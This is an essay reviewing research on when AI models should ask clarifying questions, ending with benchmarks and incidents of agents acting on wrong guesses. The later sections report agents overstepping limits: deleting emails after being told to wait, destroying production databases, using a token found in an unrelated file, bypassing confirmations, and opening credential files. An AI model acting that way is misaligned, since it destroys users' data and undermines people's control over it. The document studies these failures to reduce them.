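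None of these studies tested whether people tire of clarifying questions in the same way. They probably would if most of the questions had obvious answers. But the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed still stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than requested, so they might welcome a question that prevented these mistakes. Their willingness to let agents work alone varied more between developers than between activities, so no single rate of asking is likely to suit everyone.

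### When people answer, and when they don't

Outside programming, people seem quite willing to answer questions if they see the point. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 people asked a chatbot about their own health.

In one study, ten people tried two versions of an assistant. The first answered at once and then asked questions, while the second asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight preferred the second. Participants said the conversation felt more human. One compared it to talking to a doctor, and another sometimes had trouble working out how much information to give.

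The second study used a chatbot that placed its questions within or after long answers. Only one person in ten answered any of them directly. The others hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think the answers mattered, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". So an assistant that answers and asks in the same message, as OpenAI recommends for the question about colleges in Rochester, may get no reply even from someone willing to give one.

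Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer into a side panel, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. In the last study, 130 people used this design and an ordinary chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They found the questioning design more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use or which they would choose next time. Conversations about the cause of a symptom took 5.0 turns with the questioning design and 3.3 with the ordinary one. For other health topics, the difference was not significant. The two designs differed in both layout and questions, so the study can't show how much each contributed. People using the questioning design also always had a provisional answer in view while they replied.

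*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* measures how many questions people answer when they are free to stop. In 456 rounds, 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture they could see. They described the picture, and the assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time. People answered a median of three questions per round, and in at least a quarter of rounds they answered one or none.

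Half the rounds used an ordinary model and half used one trained to ask more informative questions.

| Average per round | Ordinary model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions and finished about a minute and a half sooner, and the images matched slightly better. But they read and wrote more words. The number of questions is therefore only a rough measure of burden, since one may need a one-word answer and another a paragraph. The researchers suggest that people may have stopped sooner because they felt they had communicated enough, rather than because they ran out of patience. The participants were paid, hoped for a bonus and could see the right answer, so three questions is no guide to what someone would tolerate at work.

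### What makes a question feel useful

Search engines used clarifying questions before chat assistants did. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) reviews this work, including a study of Bing's click logs in which a clarification pane on the results page improved users' experience. In a study of voice search, people had a better experience when the system asked for clarification, even if it performed no better afterwards.

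The wording of a question matters. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (2024) reports an analysis that found specific and longer questions more useful. Zou, Sun and colleagues' *Asking Clarifying Questions* gives "What song information are you looking for?" as an example of a poor question, since it leaves all the clarifying to the user. A question can also be too technical for the user to answer, as some of the coding agents' questions were.

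*Is That Clear?* used questions that avoided both problems. Each question offered two options, such as fitting a new lock yourself or paying for a visit, and gave a benefit and a drawback of both. GPT-5 wrote three candidates for each question, and two researchers chose the best. The 90 people who answered the questions rated their usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They were a little more satisfied with the assistant than the 90 people who got a response straight away (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale).

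The ratings are for carefully chosen questions, only two per task. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, which found that clarifying questions raised people's trust and confidence but could also take more mental effort.

### Satisfied users check less

In *Is That Clear?*, each person judged three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the user needed a lock fitted within a week, and one response recommended a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

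| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had stated their preferences asked for fewer changes to suit their taste and accepted more of the correct responses, which are both benefits. But they also accepted more of the faulty responses. Among people who answered questions, 37% pointed out a mistake when it was in a part of the task the assistant hadn't asked about, compared with 23% when the assistant had asked about that part. Someone who has just said they will fit a lock themselves, and sees that the plan respects this, may feel that installation is settled.

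The researchers could not tell whether this came from the exchange itself or from a response that matched people's choices. They put planned mistakes in every response, so the questions had no chance to prevent them. In real use, a question might prevent more errors than it causes users to miss. Still, a user who has answered a question may not carefully check what the assistant does with the answer.

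### Novices and experts

Someone who has used the tool for 750 sessions may still know little about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies task knowledge in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model rated each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The agent took about 12 actions per message from an expert and about five per message from a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

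Novices might therefore gain the most from being asked questions, but they may also be the least able to answer them. The kind of question probably matters more than the number. In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An accountant who has never programmed can say which rules a script must enforce, but not which programming library it should use. Anthropic didn't compare how novices and experts responded to questions, so the claim that the kind of question matters more is an inference from who made the decisions. The ratings also depended partly on how precisely users gave directions, which by itself would help an agent do more per message.

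### Time and satisfaction over a whole task

Each of these studies leaves out some of the effects that questions have on users. *Is That Clear?* counts people's time only from the moment the response arrived, so the 26 seconds they saved on reading it don't account for the time they spent answering questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* includes the time spent on questions but no satisfaction ratings. Sayres and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with a conversation but told them not to act on what the chatbot said, so the study doesn't show whether the advice worked. Anthropic had records of real work, but its article doesn't report how long users took to answer the agent's questions or whether they thought the questions were worth answering.

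These studies came closest to varying the number of questions when they compared asking some with asking none, or asking many before an answer with asking some after it. A better experiment would have people do several days of their own work with an agent that asks zero, two or five questions per job. It would measure the total time until they had a usable result, including time spent on corrections and time lost to questions that interrupted other work. It would also ask for their opinion after each reply and again at the end of the week, when they had discovered any mistakes.

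## Whether training discourages questions

Assistants ask clarifying questions less often than people do at the same points in a conversation, and several researchers suspect that training has taught them to guess. Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the preferred ones.

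Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that the third stage of training discourages clarifying questions. The question "Who played Annie?" illustrates their reasoning.

1. The question fits three films. One reply names the actress in the 1982 film, and the other asks which film the user means.
2. A rater compares the two. The rater is reading somebody else's message and may have no particular film in mind, so the first reply looks complete and the second looks like no help at all.
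3. The question would have paid off one turn later, when the user said "the 2014 one" and got the right name. The comparison stops before that turn.
4. The answer wins, and the model becomes slightly less likely to ask next time.

### What preference training did to one model

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in UltraFeedback, a large public set of comparisons between replies. They found that 13.8% of the winning replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the losing ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a language model judged the replies and the count includes needless questions, which deserved to lose.

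They also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on example replies and then on these comparisons, and tested it at ten points in each stage. Training on the example replies had no clear effect on how closely the model's timing matched that of human experts. During training on the comparisons, the match got steadily worse, both for questions and for acknowledgements such as "I see". The match also worsened in a family of models that other researchers had trained on human ratings.

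But even before preference training, Mistral asked for clarification in only about 0.5% of its messages in emotional-support conversations, compared with 3% for the human supporters. After preference training the rate was 0.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Preference training made the model's timing less like a person's, but it can't be the main reason this model so rarely asks for clarification.

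### Judging a reply by the conversation it leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed extending the comparison by another turn. They used factual questions for which several annotators had given different acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted.

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. For each clarifying question, a simulator plays every user in turn and replies as that user would. A second model then answers.
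3. The score of a clarifying question is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The score of the direct answer is the share of users it already satisfies.
4. The higher score wins, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

If an assistant answers "Who played Annie?" by naming the 1982 actress, it satisfies one user in three, while asking "Which film?" can satisfy all three. If there were only one film, both replies would satisfy everyone and the direct answer would be better.

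The test used 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below, from 0 to 100, combine the share of the model's answers that somebody wanted with the share of wanted answers that the model gave. The "ordinary ratings" came from a program trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
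| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by ordinary ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, ranked by the later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking clarifying questions by the answers they later led to scored 4 to 6 points higher than ranking them by ordinary ratings. However, the ordinary ratings only compared clarifying questions with one another, so the experiment did not test whether raters prefer an answer over a clarifying question, which is the preference that is supposed to discourage asking. The experiment shows that looking a turn ahead produces better questions, but not how much ordinary ratings cause models to guess.

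Asking also raised scores on questions that were already clear, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the exchange helps a model find the right answer. The simulated user, which knew the wanted answer, may instead have given hints. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can rule out other answers without stating the right one.

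### Requests that arrive in pieces

Benchmarks may also discourage questions. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, point out that researchers mostly test models on complete requests in a single message. These requests leave nothing to clarify, and a model that replies with a question gets no marks. A developer who compares two versions of a model by these scores has no reason to prefer the one that asks better questions.

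To see what this kind of testing misses, Laban and colleagues split complete tasks into pieces. One task was a school math problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, then added one detail per message. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no more details to add.

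Scores fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks for two OpenAI models.

| How the details arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, each repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
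| One per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second row shows that splitting up the wording did little harm. In the last row, the final message to GPT-4o contained the same list as in the second row, but the model scored 14 points lower, so something earlier in the conversation was hurting its performance.

Laban and colleagues blame early guessing, among other habits. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models that made their first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, and those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. Part of this difference may come from how the timing was measured, because a right answer ended the conversation and so a correct first attempt always fell in the last fifth. But program length also supports their explanation. Correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written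 in one go, which suggests that models kept building on their old guesses.

The simulated user supplied the next detail whether or not the model asked for it. The experiment therefore measures the harm of answering too soon, but provides little evidence of how much a good question would have helped.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* and put the details in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 still fell from 92.7% to 48.5%. They regard the early guess as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies, since the model answers as it would for an average user. They also argue that bigger models and more training can't close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

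That is true of the first message but not of the last, by which time the user has supplied everything. The paper's own remedy suggests this too. When a second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request before GPT-5.2 answered, the score rose to 72.6%. One of the second model's rules was to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's, so some of the gain probably came from discarding the assistant's early guesses.

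Training can also help models handle requests that arrive in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete version, and the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Training of this kind could make a wrong first guess less harmful without making a model ask more questions. It would also help when a user gives a wrong detail and corrects it later. Methods that stop a model from answering too early don't help in that case, as *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) notes.

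### Rewarding good questions

Other researchers have trained models directly on the results of the models' own questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of fictional people, such as the owner of a struggling Brooklyn bistro, and ideal answers to everyday requests, tailored to each person. Another model played the person, and Mistral 7B, which couldn't see the description, asked it up to three questions.

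The reward for a conversation was the probability that the original Mistral would write GPT-4's ideal answer after reading it. The researchers kept the best of ten conversations for each pairing of a person and a request, trained Mistral on those, and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. When two other models played the person, this figure peaked at 65% and 62%, so the questions were partly tuned to one simulated user.

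*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the ones that earn the highest reward more likely. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, deleted between 1 and 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked questions and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of the deleted details that the description recovered.

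The simulated user had the original description and was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. One version answered every question, while the other simulated impatience by becoming more likely to stop as the conversation went on.

The training compared each attempt with the average of 32 attempts at the same request. If every attempt guessed that a kitchen had a window, the guess gave none of them an advantage, so the training favoured details that only a good question would bring out. With a patient user, the assistant recovered 78% of the deleted details, up from 28% before training, using the same number of questions. When it couldn't ask, it recovered 14%, about the same as before, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, part of this improvement carried over to real users.

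Training with impatient simulated users was meant to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it didn't help. When tested with impatient simulated users, the assistant trained with them recovered 66% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69%.

In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question users before a research agent starts work. They began with 50 research tasks and the marking criteria for the finished reports. They deleted limits from each request and treated these as the user's hidden wishes, along with preferences implied by the criteria, such as which aspect of a market to concentrate on. They first trained the model on 2,347 written exchanges, then added a second round that included conversations with a simulated user that had the list of wishes.

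A question earned up to 2 points for its similarity to a wish worth asking about at that stage, and 1 more if it asked only one thing. In the second round, a question that repeated an earlier one lost its similarity points and received a penalty that grew with each repeat. An otherwise proper question that asked only one thing scored −3 on the first repeat and −7 on the second.

In testing, about 36% of the model's questions matched a hidden wish, and the questions covered about 27% of the wishes. (The paper's definitions swap these two figures, but its results for shorter and longer conversations fit this reading.) For the built-in questions of OpenAI's research agent, the figures were 11% and 7%. The table shows scores for the overall quality of the finished reports.

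| Research agent | No questions | Its own questions | Luo and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | not tested | 42.1 |

These gains are partly due to the test's design, because the hidden wishes came from the grading criteria. On a benchmark that used real people's profiles, the model still improved all four agents' reports, though usually by less than a point out of ten.

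### Models that ask too much

A model rewarded for asking questions can end up doing little else. When Andukuri and colleagues trained Mistral only on its best questions, it lost the ability to answer, and its results got worse with each round of training. They prevented this by also training it on the answers that its previous version had given after each conversation. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers didn't work, because GPT-4 had seen a description of the user, and Mistral learned to state facts that users had never mentioned.

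Luo and colleagues used penalties to reduce pointless questions. Without the penalties, the model wrote individual questions that were just as good in a test on fixed conversations, but in live conversations only 13% of its questions matched a hidden wish, because it repeated itself and drifted off the subject. Their reward also discourages questions about facts the agent could look up, because the list of wishes excludes anything the agent could find by searching. Such a question would have little to match and would earn few points.

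Neither precaution teaches a model when to stop asking. Luo and colleagues' model always asked nine questions, more than most people describing a picture were willing to answer. In the picture study, the assistant trained with exactly as many questions as there were missing details. When it could stop at any point, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details.

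Zhang and colleagues' tie rule affects when a model asks, but it spares users a question only when their request is already clear. If 80% of users mean Rochester, New York, for example, a direct answer satisfies only those users and a question can satisfy everyone, so the question scores higher, although OpenAI wants its models to guess in this case. None of these four methods lowers the reward to account for the time a user spends on a useful question, so the reward omits the trade-off that Horvitz built into LookOut.

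### Other explanations for the guessing

A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can also suppress questions, and OpenAI's sample instructions for agents are meant to do so. That may be partly why the rate of asking in AM-Bench depended more on the harness than on the model. But Laban and colleagues gave their models only the background needed for each task, such as a list of database tables, with no advice on whether to ask. On four of the six tasks, the models still mostly attempted a full answer to the first message.

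Pretraining may also discourage questions. Books and web pages seldom contain questions about what the reader meant, so a model that has learned to continue such text may go straight to an answer. This would fit Mistral's low rate of clarification before preference training. But by then Mistral had also been trained to imitate a set of example conversations, and the assistant asked a question in only 12% of them. Either the documents or the examples could have taught it to answer at once.

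The habit seems easy to change, whatever its source. Zhang and colleagues started with models that had only been pretrained, and several thousand examples were enough to make them ask every time. Teaching them when to ask was much harder. When their version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random.

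## What a wrong guess costs when the assistant can act

If an assistant names the wrong actress, the user loses a few seconds. If an agent guesses wrong about which of a project's old branches to delete, it may destroy a colleague's work before anyone sees the guess. Under the rule for asking or acting, an agent should ask more readily as the possible loss grows, but experiments in 2026 suggest that agents hardly do this.

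### Vague instructions for live systems

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families, such as deleting a stale branch, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each family comes from a documented accident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. For example, GitLab's deletion of its own production database in 2017 inspired the tasks that involve destroying data.

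The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family, then varied it in three ways:

- **The action** had four levels of clarity. The vaguest gave little context and hinted that the system was in live use.
- **The target** also had four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fitted several objects.
- **The stakes** had two levels. The operation affected either a contained area or a shared one where nobody could undo a mistake.

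Each task had 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. Only the wording varied, so the correct action was the same in every version.

A program scored each run by comparing the files, command logs and services before and after it. The researchers had listed by hand what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The agents ran in sealed-off containers with confirmation switched off, so no person could stop a bad command.

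| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
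| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but that range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% crossed at least one boundary. When the agents did not act, they mostly asked a question or stopped after a plan or a trial run, and almost never refused.

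These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because only one prompt in 32 was fully explicit. Ji and colleagues also caution against using the rates to predict accidents where people approve an agent's actions. Two of the three models were small, and a larger model might do better.

### A vague target matters more than high stakes

The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, with the five configurations pooled.

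| What varied | Safe success, clearest or lowest level | Safe success, vaguest or highest level | Wrong object, clearest or lowest level | Wrong object, vaguest or highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 50.9% | 29.4% | 31.9% | 50.4% |
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Stakes | 42.4% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |

An agent can often work out a vague action if it knows the object, since only a few actions make sense for something like an expired test file. But if the instruction fits four files, the agent picks a plausible one and is usually wrong. Even when the instruction was at its clearest and named the target, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the task's scope.

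Agents acted about as often in high-stakes runs (64.0%) as in low-stakes runs (65.5%), and their actions were equally good in both. The test of stakes was weaker than the others, because it had only two levels and the agents learned of the danger only from the wording. Still, the effect was small in all five configurations. In terms of the rule, the agents became a little more cautious when a guess was more likely to be wrong, but not when a wrong guess would do more damage.

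Questions followed the same pattern, with agents asking more as the target became vaguer. This is probably because a vague target makes it easy to think of a question, such as "Which of these three branches?" High stakes give an agent a reason to ask but don't make it clear what to ask.

How often an agent asked depended mostly on the model. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek almost never asked. But Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues recommend choosing a harness that gives the model an explicit way to ask. Their results support this less than they suggest, because Codex-5.1-mini overstepped about as often in both harnesses (32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode), and its safe successes were lower in Codex (15.5% against 25.3%). Its extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and trial runs more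 than wrong actions. Some of those correct actions may have been lucky guesses, though, and the harnesses differ in other ways.

How often agents exceeded a task's scope also depended on the kind of system. When a task changed one self-contained thing, such as a work ticket or a build file, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate rose to 60% for tasks on deployment and network traffic, and to 77% for tasks on capacity and monitoring. An agent that silences one alert by editing a shared settings file may also silence other people's alerts. Ji and colleagues advise keeping a person in the loop for such systems.

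### Rules the user forgot to mention

AM-Bench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, removes goals, context or rules from tasks. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version of each task, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the rules were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about the same as with complete instructions. They obeyed the missing rules in 4.7% of runs and asked a question in 4.9%. None of these runs both finished the work and obeyed the rules.

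Breaking a rule often meant reading something private. In one task, the agent had to write a report from a website's access logs. When the rule was ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes opened a security file that contained secrets. Its reports were byte-for-byte identical whether or not it had opened the file, so a user who checked the report would have found nothing wrong.

The 4.7% partly measures how agents respond to misleading labels, because the researchers changed some of the tool descriptions along with the rules. The complete version of the log task labelled the private material as private, while the ambiguous version presented it as useful for validation. But in another task, an agent opened a packet of root credentials, which give access to an entire account. A careful person would probably have asked first, even without a rule against opening it.

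The results give little support for choosing a model or a harness without considering the other. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth of five when they were incomplete. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

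Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, but nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw. Agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs with NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. Without NullClaw, the models differed more than the harnesses did, so the apparent conflict with Ji and colleagues' results mostly disappears.

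Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by substituting the results the same agent got when its instructions were complete. They estimated that answers would have raised completion from 13.8% to 38.0% when the goal was missing. Compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4% when the rules were missing, because so few agents asked.

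### Acting beyond what the user authorised

An agent can also overstep without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She has lost nothing important, but the agent made decisions when she had asked only for suggestions.

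The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counted as finishing, and the actions the user had not authorised. The agent could always finish without those actions, but no access control blocked them. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, each with low and high reasoning effort.

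Agents acted outside their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overall, the rate was nearly the same at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low (19.3%), and it was also 19.1% among runs that finished the task.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task came from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, or from a variation on one, and each put some pressure on the agent to do it again, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other violations.

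As in UnderSpecBench, the possible harm made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether an unauthorised action would cause direct harm, agents took the action 17.9% of the time when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%), perhaps partly because developers train models to resist such instructions.

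Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The pattern held for every model and harness, but asking may not have caused it, since a cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, whereas a real user might approve one without looking closely. Even the lower rate is about one run in seven, so many agents asked about one thing and then overstepped on another.

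### Five accidents

A clarifying question prevents a mistake only if the agent has misunderstood what the user wants. Some of the best-known accidents had other causes.

In one of the real cases behind Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent misread the user's intent. The user asked it to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and it posted on the forum from the user's account. In the researchers' recreation, the post included sensitive code. "Consult the forum" could mean reading it or asking there, and the question "May I post?" would have settled which the user meant.

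Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave a much clearer instruction. In February 2026 she connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The agent probably lost her instruction when it ran out of room for text and shortened what it had read so far. It had no need to ask whether it could delete the messages, because she had already told it to wait.

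A 2025 accident involving the coding service Replit looks similar. Danilchenko writes in *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that Replit's agent destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

A third kind of accident is a **plain execution error**. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for routine chores. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He later recovered them through Dropbox. The agent had no reason to ask whether he wanted to keep his notes, because his request was clear and the mistake was in carrying it out.

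The most widely reported accident is harder to classify. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It sent the command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Deleting the volume, which held the live database, also deleted the backups.

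The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that rental firms had customers arriving the next morning and no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data.

Ji and colleagues blame an unclear instruction, because nothing in the user's request restricted the agent to the staging environment. Crane's account doesn't fit that explanation well. Nobody had mentioned deleting anything, so a more precise request might not have stopped the agent. The agent also had a standing rule not to run irreversible commands unless the user requested them. Read literally, the rule covered only commands in git, the program that stores versions of code, but its purpose obviously applied here too.

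When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Live Science warns that such a confession is text that fits the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. If the explanation is accurate, the agent misunderstood the system rather than Crane's wishes, and it could have checked by reading Railway's documentation. Asking Crane what he meant would not have helped. Asking for permission to delete the volume might have prevented the accident if the request said what was on it, but Crane might have agreed to a request that mentioned only "a staging volume".

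### When few actions are irreversible

In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but such actions can still cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of each kind wrong, and that a reversible mistake does 1 unit of harm and an irreversible one does 1,000. On average, the 992 reversible actions would cause about 10 units of harm and the eight irreversible ones 80. The irreversible actions would cause more harm in total whenever an irreversible mistake was more than 124 times as bad as a reversible one.

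The chance of taking an irreversible action also grows with the length of the job. If each action has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions has about a 55% chance of including at least one. The true chance is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster.

At this low rate, an agent that asked before every irreversible action would ask about once in 125 actions, which few users would find a burden. Users might also read a rare question more carefully than a routine approval prompt.

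But the agent would have to know which actions are irreversible, and this depends on the system as much as on the action. When the PocketOS agent acted, Railway users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume through the website, but a deletion by direct command took effect at once. An outsider who classified actions from logs could easily get this wrong, as the agent apparently did.

### Asking, previewing, undoing and blocking

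Developers have four main ways to limit the damage from a wrong action. The table shows how each would probably have worked in four of the five accidents. It leaves out Replit's, which resembles Yue's.

| Remedy | Forum post | Yue's inbox | PocketOS | Baude's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | Yes | No, she had already told it to wait | Only if it asked permission to delete | No |
| The user approves a preview | Yes | Yes, if the email program required it | Yes, if it named the live database | Yes, if it listed the deletions |
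| The user can undo the action | No, others may have read the code | Yes, if deleted mail goes to a bin | Yes | Yes, through Dropbox |
| A limit outside the model blocks it | Yes, with no right to post | Yes, with read-only access | Yes, with a narrower token | Difficult, since the agent had to edit the files |

**Asking** is the only one of the four remedies that depends on the model noticing its own doubt. It would have worked best in the forum case, where the agent had to notice that "consult" has two meanings. In the other cases, the agent either had a clear instruction or was wrong about something it apparently never questioned.

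A preview protects users only if they read it and the agent can't bypass it. Railway already let users review a batch of changes before making them, and its dashboard asked people to confirm before they deleted a project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the agent skipped these protections by sending its command through an older route. That route existed for automated scripts, which carry out decisions someone has already made.

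**Undoing** a mistake doesn't require anyone to have predicted it, but somebody has to notice it in time. After the accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by direct command. OpenAI similarly tells its models to prefer actions that the user can reverse. But nobody can undo a disclosure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which describes an experiment in supervising an agent, distinguishes unrequested actions from unrequested use of data, such as reading someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip. Restoring a backup can't reverse that use of data, or the exposure of the secrets that agents read in AM-Bench.

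**Limits outside the model** work even if both the agent and the user are careless, because the system refuses the command, but they depend on whoever sets the permissions. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses. He wrote that Railway neither warned that the token could also delete volumes nor offered narrower ones. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token could do far more than the job required.

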